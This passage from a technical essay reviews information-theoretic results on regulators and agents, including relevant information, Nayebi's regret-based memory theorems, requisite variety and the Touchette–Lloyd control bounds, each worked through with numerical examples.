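Suppose instead that it has to name the state correctly 75% of the time. Someone who sees the regulator's answer can then identify S by learning whether the answer is right, which takes 0.811 bits on average, and if it is wrong, which of the other three states is the true one. The second step takes at most log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits and is necessary a quarter of the time. H(S|R) is therefore at most 0.811 + 0.25 × 1.585 = 1.208 bits, and

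I(S;R) ≥ 2 − 1.208 = 0.792 bits.

A regulator reaches this minimum by spreading its errors evenly, naming the true state with probability 3/4 and each of the other three with probability 1/12.

A deterministic regulator with the same success rate has to give the correct answer in three states and repeat one of those answers in the fourth, so its action carries 1.5 bits of information about the state. Conant and Ashby treated random choice as unnecessary complexity, but here it almost halves that information.

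| Success rate | Bits for naming odd or even | Bits for naming the state |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.208 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 0.792 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 1.373 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 1.903 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 |

The first improvements take less information than later ones. In the harder task, reaching 25% takes no information, going from 25% to 50% takes 0.208 bits, and going from 75% to 100% takes 1.208 bits.

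To calculate such a curve in general, Polani and colleagues minimise

I(S;R) − βE[U],

where β is the number of bits that a unit of utility is worth. The best policy makes P(r|s) proportional to P(r) × 2^(βu(r,s)), where P(r) is how often the regulator takes action r overall. As P(r) depends in turn on the policy, an algorithm named after Blahut and Arimoto calculates each from the other until they settle. At 75% success in the naming task, the true state is nine times as likely an answer as any particular wrong one, so β = log₂ 9 = 3.17. One more percentage point of success then takes about 0.03 bits. A very large β leaves only the optimal actions.

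Polani and colleagues applied the method to a colony of cells that reproduces if it reaches 100 cells. At each step the colony invests some of its cells in growth. The invested cells double in number with probability 0.4 and otherwise die, while the number of remaining cells falls by a fixed proportion. When that proportion was a half, the best strategy needed 4.84 bits of information about the colony's size and gave the colony an average probability of reproducing of about 0.28. Giving up 0.01 of that probability cut the information needed to 1.73 bits, and a strategy that used almost no information still achieved 0.20. A theorem that covers only exactly optimal regulators would apply only to the strategy that needed 4.84 bits.

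### Rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck

Engineers know this kind of curve from rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits a compressed description needs when a given amount of error is allowed. The state corresponds to the original signal, the action to the reconstruction, and the lost utility to the error, or distortion.

*Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) uses the theory to describe consumers with limited attention and restates a standard result for normally distributed quantities. Halving the tolerated squared error always takes another half bit. With several independent quantities, the best use of a limited capacity starts with the most variable ones and may ignore the others. Suppose a regulator has to estimate two quantities in its system, with variances of 16 and 1. The best regulator with 2 bits uses both bits on the first quantity and carries no information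 about the second, which leaves a total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. Using 1 bit on each would leave 4 + 0.25 = 4.25.

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, compresses X into a summary T while keeping information about a second variable designated as relevant. If that variable is S and T must keep all the information about it, the smallest T is the posterior. Polani and colleagues instead let the agent's actions determine what is relevant, on the principle that information about the world matters to an agent only if it can guide what the agent does.

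In rate-distortion theory, these bit counts usually describe the memory needed per state when many states are stored together. A regulator that compresses many independent states together can get close to 0.792 bits per state at 75% success, but a memory for a single state needs at least three possible contents and 1.5 bits of entropy to reach the same success rate. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) therefore counts the possible contents of an AI agent's memory directly, and measures the worst loss over all histories instead of the average. By that measure, two contents are enough to name odd or even without loss. Three contents are no better than one for naming the state, because at least two states still share the same content, and a deterministic rule must fail in one of them.

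### Sequences of actions

Polani and colleagues measured the information in each decision separately, even when the agent acts many times. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, extend the idea to whole sequences. Their agent moves through a series of states, and each action changes the probabilities of the next state. What they call information-to-go is the expected total, over all future steps, of

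log₂ [P(s′|s,r) / P̂(s′)] + log₂ [π(r′|s′) / π̂(r′)],

where s′ is the next state, r′ is the next action, P̂ gives equal probability to all states, and π̂ is how often the policy takes each action when averaged over those states. The first term measures how far the current state and action narrow down the next state. The second measures how much the next action depends on the state in which the agent takes it.

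Tishby and Polani minimise information-to-go minus β times the expected future reward, using a recursion that combines the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with Bellman's equation, the standard way to calculate long-run value step by step. They tested the method in a maze where the agent lost one point for every step. When β was small, the agent wandered almost at random and took a long time to reach the exit. As β grew, it used more information and its routes became shorter. For very large β, the method yields the policy with the least information-to-go among those with the shortest routes.

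*A space of goals* (2021) describes relevant information as essentially the single-decision version of information-to-go, but the two measure slightly different things. In a deterministic maze with 64 cells, each move adds log₂ 64 = 6 bits to information-to-go through its first term alone, even if the agent always goes left. Tishby and Polani deferred calculating the agent's own share, studying agents with memory, and proving that the recursion always converges.

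*Subjective Distortion* (2026) studies agents whose reward depends on their past actions as well as the current state. It caps the average number of bits per step that the agents can learn about the states, but allows those bits to be about any part of the sequence, including future states. Its limits therefore describe the best an agent could do, and a real agent may do worse.

### Bits in the action and bits in the regulator

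Relevant information depends only on the policy, so it is a behavioural measure, but it does put a lower limit on what passes through a regulator. If the regulator's only access to S is through a memory M, then

I(S;R) ≤ I(S;M) ≤ H(M),

because no processing of M can add information about S. A regulator that always names odd or even correctly must therefore have at least 1 bit in its memory, however it is built.

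A regulator may well take in more information than its decisions need. For example, a tennis club host might work out the total number of guests but act only on whether it is odd.

*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) raises a similar problem for economists whose models penalize decision-makers for the mutual information between their action and their surroundings. Suppose one of two buttons opens a door. One fair coin determines whether the door needs the red or the blue signal, and another determines which button sends which signal. Knowing the correct button gives 1 bit of information about the two coins together and none about either alone. A person can find that button by learning only how the coins are related, which takes 1 bit, or by looking up each coin, which takes 2, and will press the same button either way.

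The measure also leaves out the knowledge built into the policy. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) quantifies how much the optimal policy reveals about the environment. If each of the mⁿ mappings from n states to m actions is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, it reveals n log₂ m bits. With four states and two actions, identifying the best policy gives 4 bits about the environment, whereas following the odd-or-even policy takes only 1 bit about the state each time.

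## What near-optimal performance requires of memory

The two-stage theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* covers only regulators that choose a best action every time, and no finite series of trials could show that a real regulator never errs. One can't ignore small errors, because a regulator that performs slightly worse can sometimes keep much less information, as with the cell colony in the previous section.

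A more useful theorem would use a measured level of performance to place a limit on what the memory can have lost. Aran Nayebi, who works on machine learning and neuroscience at Carnegie Mellon University, proves several theorems of this kind in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026).

### Tests and bets

A test consists of a sequence of actions α and a set W of possible observation sequences. Its success probability p is the probability that taking the actions α after the history h produces a sequence in W. The history is everything the regulator has observed and done so far, and it takes the place of the observation X.

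In the example of the machine with three alarms, an alarm may sound during the night, but all three are silent by morning. The test is to run the machine for an hour, and W contains one result, "it stops". If faulty machines always stop within the hour and machines without a fault never do, p is the chance of a fault.

To bet on a test, the regulator reports either that the result will be in W or that it won't. The actions α then follow regardless of the report, and the regulator wins if it was right. Its best chance of winning is V* = ½ + m, where m = |p − ½| is the margin of the bet. Suppose the regulator makes the worse bet with probability w. It then wins with probability

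V = (1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.

Normalised regret is the share of the best achievable performance that the regulator loses:

δ = 1 − V/V* = 2mw/(½ + m) = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

| Signal in the night | Chance that the machine stops | Margin | Better bet | Regret if the bet is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell or red lamp | 0.9 | 0.4 | Stops | 0.889 |
| Buzzer | 0.6 | 0.1 | Stops | 0.333 |
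| No alarm | 0.1 | 0.4 | Doesn't stop | 0.889 |

A regulator that makes the wrong bet 5% of the time after hearing the bell has a regret of 0.05 × 0.889 = 0.044. If p were exactly one half, both bets would be equally good, and we could not tell from the regret how the regulator chose.

The multiplier 4m/(1 + 2m) grows with the margin, so on any bet with a margin of at least γ, the probability of the wrong bet is at most δ/c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). Nayebi applies this bound to the average regret over many histories and tests, so the regulator may fail badly on a few of them. If the regulator's average regret is 0.02 and half of the bets have a margin of at least 0.4, then it chooses wrongly on those bets at most 0.02/(0.5 × 0.889) = 4.5% of the time.

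That alone requires no memory. If nearly every machine were faulty, a regulator that always bet on "stops" would do well, much like the constant regulators that troubled critics of the 1970 theorem. Nayebi therefore requires the evaluation to include confident bets in both directions.

### A floor under regret

Suppose the regulator's bets depend on the history only through its memory, M. Two histories can end in the same observation, such as a night with the bell and a night with no alarm, both followed by a silent morning. If M is the same after both, the regulator must bet on "stops" with the same probability q in each case. It then makes the wrong bet with probability 1 − q after the bell and q after the quiet night. These probabilities average to one half for any q, so the average regret over the two histories is 0.889/2 = 0.444, and randomizing the bets cannot reduce it.

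The memory theorem extends this to a whole evaluation. Draw a pair of histories and a test at random, and let a be the probability that the memory merges the two histories although the test calls for opposite bets on them, each with a margin of at least γ. The average regret is then at least

a × c(γ)/2.

With a margin of 0.4 and 10% of cases merged, average regret is at least 0.1 × 0.889/2 = 0.044. A regulator with an average regret of 0.01 can have merged at most 2 × 0.01/0.889 = 2.25% of such cases.

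A memory that merges the bell and the buzzer may have no regret, because both call for the same bet. Merging the buzzer with silence gives a regret floor of 0.333/2 = 0.167, because the buzzer has a margin of only 0.1. The regulator can reach this floor by always betting that the machine won't stop. The floor also depends on frequency. If confident, opposite bets on merged histories make up one case in a thousand, the floor is only 0.0004.

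The theorem rests on the idea that if a regulator reacts differently to identical observations, and not by chance, something inside it must differ. Nayebi goes further by showing how much memory loss a given regret allows, without assuming that the regulator calculates posteriors or has the smallest possible memory.

Yamin and colleagues use a similar argument for two environments in which the best action in a given state differs. They prove a lower limit on how much the distribution of the agent's memory contents on reaching that state must differ between the environments. Suppose the agent always reaches the state, the right action is worth 1 more than any other, and later rewards count in full. If the agent falls short of the best policy by 0.1 in each environment, the two distributions must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

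Yamin and colleagues also tested trained agents in a small maze, where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent knows whether its goal is up or down. In one of the two environments, the up and down controls are swapped. After training, an agent without memory reached its goal in 19% of episodes, compared with the 50% expected from picking an arm at random. It often dithered at the fork. An agent that saw the last few steps succeeded 88% of the time, and agents with a recurrent memory 75% to 78%. When the agents first reached the fork, a linear classifier couldn't identify the environment from any agent's internal state. Once the agents with memory had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time.

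The maze doesn't quite satisfy the theorem's conditions. Yamin and colleagues compare an agent with the best policy for the environment it is in, but when the agent first arrives, it has seen nothing that distinguishes one environment from the other. No agent can do well enough in both to meet the theorem's standard, so the experiment only illustrates the idea. Nayebi instead compares a regulator with the best bet given the same history, so zero regret is always possible in principle.

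### Bets that reveal the odds

Fair bets show whether a probability is above or below one half, but may reveal nothing more. Nayebi proves this with a system that, whatever the regulator does, will show 0 forever with probability r, which is above one half, or 1 forever otherwise. If a test asks whether the result will be in a set W, the better bet is yes if W contains the sequence of all zeros and no if it doesn't. This rule is the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9. A regulator can therefore make the better bet on every possible test without revealing r or needing to remember it.

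Varying the odds fixes this. The regulator now chooses between betting that the result will be in W and taking a lottery ticket that wins with probability λ. It should bet on the test when p is above λ and take the ticket when p is below it. With ten thresholds, λ = 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, an optimal regulator bets on the test at nine of them if it heard the bell and at six if it heard the buzzer. The share of thresholds at which it bets on the test estimates p, giving 0.9 for the bell and 0.6 for the buzzer. If the regulator chooses at random, the estimate is its probability of betting on the test, averaged over the thresholds.

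With K evenly spaced thresholds, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of these estimates is at most

2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²).

For K = 10 and an average regret of 0.01, the limit on the squared error is 0.02 + 0.0025 = 0.0225, so the typical error is at most 0.15. More thresholds would barely help, because the first term alone allows an error of 0.14. With 20 thresholds, the average regret would have to be below 0.001 to limit the typical error to 0.05. With only one threshold, at one half, the squared error may be as large as 0.25 even for a perfect regulator.

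The first term reflects how regret grows as a regulator's estimate moves away from the truth. Suppose p is 0.6 but the regulator acts as if it were 0.8. It chooses wrongly only at the thresholds 0.65 and 0.75, where its chance of winning falls by 0.05 and 0.15. Its average loss over the ten thresholds is 0.02, half the squared error of 0.04. Normalised regret is never smaller than this loss, because the best chance of winning is at most 1. The second term comes from the spacing of the thresholds, since even a perfect regulator's estimate can be off by 1/(2K).

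Since the regulator's choices depend on the history only through M, two histories with the same memory produce the same estimates. If regret is low, the memory can't often merge histories with very different success probabilities, even when both are above one half. On threshold bets, merging the bell with the buzzer does increase regret.

The predictive state is the list of success probabilities for a set of tests. It resembles the posterior, but concerns only what the regulator could observe. It doesn't distinguish two hidden states that lead to the same observations under every sequence of actions, though the posterior may. In systems where each new action and observation changes the predictive state by a fixed linear rule, Nayebi shows that low regret on enough threshold bets also approximately reveals that rule.

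### When two memories must match

Nayebi also gives conditions under which two regulators must have equivalent memories. Given a margin γ, each test has a verdict of "yes", "no" or "too close to call" for each history, the last when the test's margin is below γ. A memory is minimal in this sense if it merges any two histories with the same verdict on every test. The result assumes that both regulators have minimal memories and regret approaching zero. It also assumes that whenever two histories have different verdicts, some test in the evaluation calls for opposite confident bets in the two cases. The two memories then make exactly the same distinctions, so they agree up to relabelling.

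In the machine example with γ = 0.1, the verdict on "it stops" is "yes" after any alarm and "no" after silence, and every minimal memory records only whether there was an alarm. With γ = 0.4, the verdict after the buzzer becomes "too close to call". This differs from the verdict after the bell, but no bet on the machine stopping has opposite confident answers after the bell and the buzzer, so the theorem doesn't apply.

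As in the two-stage theorem, minimality is an extra assumption that good performance doesn't imply. Nayebi connects the result to evidence that neural networks come to represent things in ways similar to one another and to brains. But relabelling can scramble a memory as thoroughly as in the example of the three switches, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that two memories will appear similar under a linear probe.

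Two further results have names that overstate what was proved. The first concerns tests that fall into separate blocks, and Nayebi calls its conclusion "informational modularity". The proof shows that a regulator with low enough regret keeps the distinctions that each block needs, but a single memory without separate modules could keep them just as well. The limit on merged cases is also looser for rarer blocks. With an average regret of 0.01 and a margin of 0.4, a block that makes up a tenth of the tests may have up to 22.5% of its cases merged. The second result is that memory must track hidden conditions that reverse the best bet. Nayebi compares such variables to emotions because they persist and affect many decisions, but makes no claim about feelings. By that standard, even a note that the night alarm rang would partly fit the comparison.

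### What behaviour reveals about causes

Similar methods can recover causal information from an agent's choices. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, which doesn't affect the system. They assume that the agent is told how the system has changed, and that it has low regret after every change in a large set, including forcing any variable to a fixed value. For almost all such problems, one can work out from its decisions approximately how the variables that affect its utility influence one another, and how strongly, though weak links may be missed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead keep the system fixed and vary the goal. Their agent sees the full state, never randomises, and achieves every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the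 best possible probability. From its choices one can estimate P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.075.

Like the threshold bets, both methods look for the point at which the agent switches from one choice to the other. Richens and colleagues have the agent choose between the goal that an action will have a certain result at most k times in n attempts and the goal that it will have that result more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches shows how likely it treats the result as being. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needn't reveal anything about these probabilities, even if it is optimal.

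Cifuentes extends the method to agents that randomise, provided their regret is below one half on every goal. The limit makes sense because an agent that knows nothing about the probabilities can toss a coin between the two goals, pursue its choice perfectly and succeed half the time, which keeps its regret to at most one half. Nayebi also allows random choices, but limits only the average regret over the goals.

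These methods reveal the effects of interventions (what would happen if the agent took a given action), but they don't always reveal counterfactuals (what would have happened if it had acted differently on a past occasion). Nayebi's proof uses two systems that can be pictured as boxes with two buttons, a lamp and a hidden coin toss. In the first box, heads lights the lamp whichever button the agent presses. In the second, the left button lights it on heads and the right button on tails. Either button lights the lamp half the time in both boxes, so every test has the same success probability and the same bets are best. Suppose the agent presses the left button and the lamp lights. The right button would also have lit it in the first box, but not in the second. The agent can't press both buttons on the same toss, so it can perform optimally on these tasks without knowing which box it has. This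 problem disappears if the state and the action fully determine what happens next.

### Who chooses the tests

All these conclusions depend on the tests. As Nayebi writes, "necessity is task-relative: different diagnostics select different structure". If the evaluation contains only near-even bets, low regret implies almost nothing about memory, and if no test separates two histories, the regulator can merge them. Wentworth's theorem likewise requires a rich enough set of tasks.

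The tests are also questions about the future, so a regulator unsurprisingly needs predictive information to answer them well. In the bets on hidden systems, the regulator only has to predict the result of the actions in α, not choose them. Nayebi argues that this loses no generality, because any agent can commit to one of two plans before it acts. But a regulator's ordinary work may never require such a choice.

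Yamin and colleagues build the dependence into their second theorem, which gives a condition for decoding the effects of actions from an agent's memory. They assume that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of each action for a set of special goals, each rewarding a particular kind of next state. One can then recover the probabilities of the next state as finely as those goals distinguish between states. In the maze, a decoder trained on one recurrent agent's memory mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common one. But good performance on the agent's original goals doesn't guarantee that its memory is good enough for the special goals.

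A thermostat can hold a room within a degree of 20°C for years and still do no better than chance at betting on whether the room would fall below 12°C after six hours without heating. Under Nayebi's theorem, holding the temperature doesn't imply any minimum amount of memory. The theorem would apply only if the thermostat also had to win the bets.

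## How many bits regulation requires

Keeping a room at a steady temperature can require information. Ashby's law of requisite variety, which predates the good regulator theorem, addresses how much. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) summed up the law as "only variety can destroy variety".

### Requisite variety in bits

Variety here is the number of distinguishable possibilities. Suppose a system has n states and its regulator has m actions, and that under any one action, different states lead to different outcomes. The regulator must use at least one of its actions in n/m or more states. Those states all have different outcomes, so at least n/m outcomes remain possible. If the dial's regulator had only actions 0 and 1, then by the law at least 3/2 outcomes, and therefore at least two, would remain possible. The regulator can limit the outcomes to two by choosing 1 when S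 = 2 and 0 otherwise, so that the dial stops at 0 or 1.

The entropy form of the law replaces the counts with bits:

H(Z) ≥ H(S) − I(S;R).

Knowing the action R can't raise the average entropy of the outcome Z, so H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R). If different states S always lead to different outcomes under each action, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the state once the action is known, so H(Z|R) ≥ H(S|R) = H(S) − I(S;R).

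*The Law of Requisite Knowledge* credits Aulin with a version that covers more cases:

H(Z) ≥ H(S) + H(R|S) − H(R) − K.

H(R|S), the regulator's ignorance, is the uncertainty about its action that remains once the disturbance is known. A dial regulator that rolls a die has 1.585 bits of variety in its actions, but all of it is ignorance, so it does not reduce the uncertainty about the dial. K stands for buffering, which is passive protection such as ear plugs.

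In the mapping sense used by the 1970 theorem, a regulator that never responds to S still counts as a model of S. Ashby's law fills this gap when there is no buffering, meaning that under any one action, different states lead to different outcomes. In such a system, a regulator that never responds to S can't remove any entropy. This limit doesn't apply to the untouched radio, because every kind of weather leads to the same station, so its K is the full 1.585 bits.

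*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, takes the law to mean that a controller can control something only to the extent that it has enough internal variety to represent it. The derivation doesn't support the word "represent", since it mentions only the controller's action. The tennis club host with the lamp has enough variety to fix the parity of the guests but has no representation of their number. The page's example of a bacterium also shows how little variety a regulator may need. The bacterium's blind moves are normally enough to find a favourable place, because it only has to stay out of danger and a great many places are equally safe.

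### Blind and sighted controllers

The physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a bound that makes no assumption about whether actions keep states apart. A system starts in state S and ends in state Z, and both come from the same set of possible states. A blind controller, which engineers call open-loop, chooses its action independently of S. A sighted one lets the action depend on S. The entropy a controller removes is H(S) − H(Z), and

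H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S;R),

where B is the most entropy that any blind controller could remove. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) makes explicit that this maximum runs over all initial distributions of the state as well as all actions.

The proof looks at one action at a time. On the occasions when a sighted controller plays r, the state has the distribution P(S|R=r). A blind controller that always played r, on a system that started with that distribution, would produce exactly the same results. So on those occasions the controller removes at most B bits. Averaging over the actions gives

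H(Z|R) ≥ H(S|R) − B.

H(Z) is at least H(Z|R), and subtracting both sides from H(S) gives the bound. B has to cover every initial distribution because P(S|R=r) could be almost anything.

If each action only permutes the states, B is zero and the bound reduces to Ashby's law. B therefore serves the same purpose as Aulin's K, with the advantage that it can be calculated from its definition.

### A bit to keep, flip or reset

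In Touchette and Lloyd's standard example, a controller can keep or flip a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A blind controller can't reduce the bit's entropy, because keeping and flipping both leave the entropy at 1 bit.

Now give the controller a sensor that shows the wrong value 10% of the time, and let it flip the bit whenever the sensor shows 1. The bit ends at 0 unless the sensor was wrong, so its final entropy is

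h(0.1) = 0.1 log₂ (1/0.1) + 0.9 log₂ (1/0.9) = 0.469 bits,

where h(e) is the binary entropy, the entropy of an event with probability e. The sensor supplies 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the starting value, and the controller removes exactly 0.531 bits.

| Actions | Sensor | Information about the bit | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, flip | None | 0 | 0 |
| Keep, flip | Wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.531 |
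| Keep, flip | Always right | 1 | 1 |
| Keep, flip | Always wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Keep, flip, reset to 0 | None | 0 | 1 |

A sensor that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. The bit then always ends at 1.

The last row adds an action that sets the bit to 0 whatever it was. A blind controller that always resets removes the whole bit of entropy, so B = 1 and regulation requires no information about the bit. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative. In a physical system, they release heat and raise the entropy of the controller and its surroundings by at least as much as the system's falls.

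In other systems, uncertainty about the state grows whatever a blind controller does. Small differences grow quickly in a chaotic system, and near the state that the controller is meant to maintain, every available action may stretch them. If even the mildest action doubles the range of possible positions at each step, uncertainty about the position grows by at least 1 bit per step under a blind controller, and a sighted one needs 1 bit of information per step just to keep the range from growing. Touchette and Lloyd worked this out for the logistic map, a simple formula that generates chaotic sequences, under a control method devised by Ott, Grebogi and Yorke.

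The bound applies to a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports analogous results for the physical entropy of systems under repeated control. For a continuing process, Touchette and Lloyd (2004) count only the information that is new at each moment, given all the controller's earlier actions.

### Information that a controller wastes

A controller can fall well short of the upper bound. Suppose the bit starts at 1 only 5% of the time, so that its entropy is 0.286 bits. The sensor with the 10% error rate still supplies 0.115 bits of information. But if the controller always acts on the sensor's reading, the bit ends at 1 in 10% of cases and its entropy rises to 0.469 bits, which makes it less predictable than if the controller had done nothing.

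Something similar happens with continuous quantities. If a room's temperature deviates from its target with a variance of 1, and a thermometer's error also has a variance of 1, both normally distributed, the thermometer supplies half a bit of information about the deviation. A controller that subtracts the full reading cancels the deviation but adds the thermometer's error, so the variance is still 1. If it subtracts half the reading, the variance falls to 0.5, which reduces the entropy by exactly half a bit. In general, Touchette and Lloyd found that the controller should subtract the reading multiplied by P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the deviation and N is the variance of the error.

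The gap between information and entropy removed also matters to anyone inferring one from the other. *Proof Explained*, a commentary on the theorem for researchers on agents, gives the example of a guessing game with five-bit strings. If the controller guesses the string correctly, the string becomes 00000; otherwise it stays the same. Here B is 1 bit. If the string is equally likely to be 11111 or 00000, a blind controller can reach this value by always guessing 11111.

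Suppose a controller sees the first four bits of a five-bit string and always guesses that the last one is 1. If all 32 strings are equally likely, it removes 2.17 of the 5 bits of entropy. An observer who knows only this can infer that the controller has at least 1.17 bits of information, though it actually has 4. The observer can get a tighter bound by using only strings that end in 1. The controller then always guesses correctly and removes 4 bits of entropy, which implies that it has at least 3 bits of information.

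### The wrong comparison

Touchette and Lloyd describe feedback control as a zero-sum game, in which each bit the controller gathers allows at most one additional bit of entropy reduction. *Proof Explained* warns that this limit does not hold when comparing a controller that observes the system with one that does not, if both act on the same system from the same starting distribution.

In a variant of the guessing game, a wrong guess replaces the string with one drawn at random from the 31 strings other than 00000. The starting string is one of two, with equal probability. A controller that learns which one, and so receives 1 bit of information, always guesses correctly and leaves no entropy. The best blind controller guesses one of the two and is wrong half the time. The string's final entropy is then 1 + 0.5 log₂ 31 = 3.48 bits, more than the 1 bit it started with. One bit of information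 therefore reduces the final entropy by 3.48 bits.

The theorem still holds because B is zero in this game. A blind controller that starts from a known string can guess it every time, but it removes no entropy because a known string has none. The sighted controller removes 1 bit with 1 bit of information, as the bound allows. But the 2004 paper also defines a controller's efficiency as the difference between the blind and sighted final entropies, divided by the information, and treats an efficiency of 1 as optimal. In this game the efficiency is 3.48.

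So a regulator can take in only a few bits and still have a very large effect by using them. For example, the combination to a safe is only a few dozen bits, but knowing it can determine what happens to everything inside.

### Bits needed to reach a goal

Adding the reset action to the keep-flip bit raises B to 1 even if the controller never resets the bit, and the bound then implies nothing about the controller's information. Suppose the goal is for the bit to end at 1. Resetting always fails because it sets the bit to 0, so a controller must know the starting value to succeed every time. The Touchette-Lloyd bound doesn't capture this requirement, because entropy is equally low whether the bit always ends at 0 or always ends at 1.

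*Proof Explained* lists a version of the bound for expected utility as an open problem. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) mentions that in 2013 Delvenne and Sandberg suggested how to extend the bound to more general cost functions. Simply replacing entropy with utility doesn't work. A policy's expected gain is an average over state-action pairs, so it can't exceed the gain from the best pair. If the baseline allows any initial distribution, a blind controller can start in that pair's state and always take its action. No sighted controller can beat that baseline, so the bound is trivial.

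An extension that appeared in August 2026 avoids this by keeping the initial distribution fixed and scoring controllers by their distance from a goal. For a goal with a single good outcome, a controller's loss is

L = Σ P(s) log₂ (1/P(success|s)).

A controller that succeeds in every state has a loss of zero, and the theorem gives it a minimum amount of information:

I(S;R) ≥ the lowest L that any blind controller can achieve.

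To prove this case, let an imitator choose actions without seeing the state, but with the same overall frequencies as the successful controller. In state s, the imitator has some probability w of picking an action that works. The controller always picks one that works, and raising the probability from w to 1 takes at least log₂(1/w) bits. Averaged over the states, log₂(1/w) is at least the imitator's loss and at most I(S;R).

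For the fair bit with a goal of 1, the best blind controller keeps the bit and flips it equally often, and has a loss of 1 bit. A perfect controller therefore needs 1 bit of information, whether or not it can also reset the bit to 0. If the goal is 0, the blind controller can reset the bit, so it has zero loss and needs no information. A person who needs to go out dressed for the weather is like the controller with a goal of 1, because staying at home, like resetting, makes the outcome predictable but defeats the purpose.

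In cases like these, where each action either works or doesn't, the bound is exact and equals the relevant information that Polani and colleagues defined. The full theorem also covers goals that call for a distribution of actions, such as a poker player's need to raise, call and fold in the right proportions. For controllers that sometimes fail, it includes a correction term that is zero when the loss is zero.

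The theorem gives a bound only if the blind loss is finite, which requires every outcome that the goal calls for to be attainable in every state. On the street that nobody can clean one day in five, every controller has an infinite loss, so the theorem gives no bound. The loss also differs from the failure rate. Suppose the bit starts at 0 nine times in ten and the goal is 1. Always flipping succeeds 90% of the time without any information, but its loss is infinite because it never succeeds from 1. The blind controller with the lowest loss, 0.469 bits, flips only nine times in ten and succeeds less often. A regulator therefore needs 0.469 bits of information to succeed every time, but may need none to succeed 90% of the time.

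### Information at every link

The bounds so far measure the information shared between the state and the action, regardless of how it passes through the regulator. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, track this information through a chain of variables. A challenge S is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sensor records S in a memory M, which determines the action R, and the action produces a response Z. The regulator succeeds if Z matches S.

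If a regulator fails with probability e, and e is below one half, each of the three links must carry at least 1 − h(e) bits. Someone who saw only the response could name the challenge with an error rate of e, so the response leaves at most h(e) bits of uncertainty about the challenge and carries at least 1 − h(e) bits about it. Processing can't create information about the challenge, so every link on the way to the response must carry at least as much. A regulator that fails 10% of the time needs 0.531 bits at each link, and a perfect one needs 1 bit.

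LuValle and colleagues measure this information by intervention. An experimenter sets one variable at random and measures how much information the next variable carries about that setting. This method excludes correlations between sensor and action that arise only because something else affects both.

The theorem assumes that the challenge is unpredictable and that the chain is the only route from challenge to response. If one response works for every challenge, as a shell protects against many predators, the regulator needs no information about the challenge. The assumption about the route excludes most of the examples here, including the dial and the keep-flip bit, because the state affects the outcome directly as well as through the regulator. With a perfect sensor, the keep-flip bit ends at 0 every time, so the outcome carries no information about the starting value. To apply the theorem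 to these examples, one has to end the chain at the action and define success as picking the right action. A controller that picks the wrong action 10% of the time then needs 0.531 bits between the starting value and its action, which matches the earlier calculation.

LuValle and colleagues warn that measuring the links by testing each place separately can miss a bit stored across several places. As with the scrambled memory of three switches, the bit may not be detectable in any one place.

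### The same bits, the opposite result

LuValle and colleagues then show that this information isn't enough for success. They compare two controllers whose sensors err 10% of the time, their memories 5% and their actuators 10%, so these links carry 0.531, 0.714 and 0.531 bits respectively. The controllers differ only in that one inverts its action, responding with 0 where the other responds with 1. Inverting a bit loses no information, so any measure built from these figures has the same value for both controllers.

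The first controller succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%. In 100,000 simulated trials of each, the success rates matched these figures, and a controller that acted at random succeeded about half the time. Without noise, every link would carry a full bit, the first controller would always succeed, and the second would never succeed.

They differ in whether their rule fits the way actions produce responses. If someone crossed the wires between the actuator and the response, the inverting controller would succeed instead, although nothing inside it had changed. *Proof Explained* raises the same point as a question for future work, since the Touchette-Lloyd theorem concerns a controller's knowledge of the state, and one would also want a theorem about its knowledge of the dynamics, the rule by which states and actions lead to new states.

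Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, prove that an optimal policy reveals n log₂ m bits about its environment for any non-constant reward, given a uniform prior over the dynamics. But an observer gains these bits by learning the policy and knowing that it is optimal, and the controller needn't be able to use them for anything else.

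Conant and Ashby's theorem left open whether a regulator's actions carry information about the state of the system it regulates. Beating the blind baseline shows that they do, whereas the actions of the untouched radio and the single-angle golf putter carry no such information. It doesn't show that anything in the regulator predicts what the system will do. On LuValle and colleagues' task, for example, a wire from a perfect sensor to a perfect actuator carries 1 bit at every link and never fails, without predicting anything.

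## Regulation measured by compressibility

The bounds in the previous section all require a probability for each state of the system, which someone with a single record of one winter's temperatures may not have. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) replaces these probabilities with the length of the shortest program that can reproduce the record. He concludes that a regulator that makes a system's output much simpler very probably carries information about that system. His main inequality is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

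### The complexity of a single string

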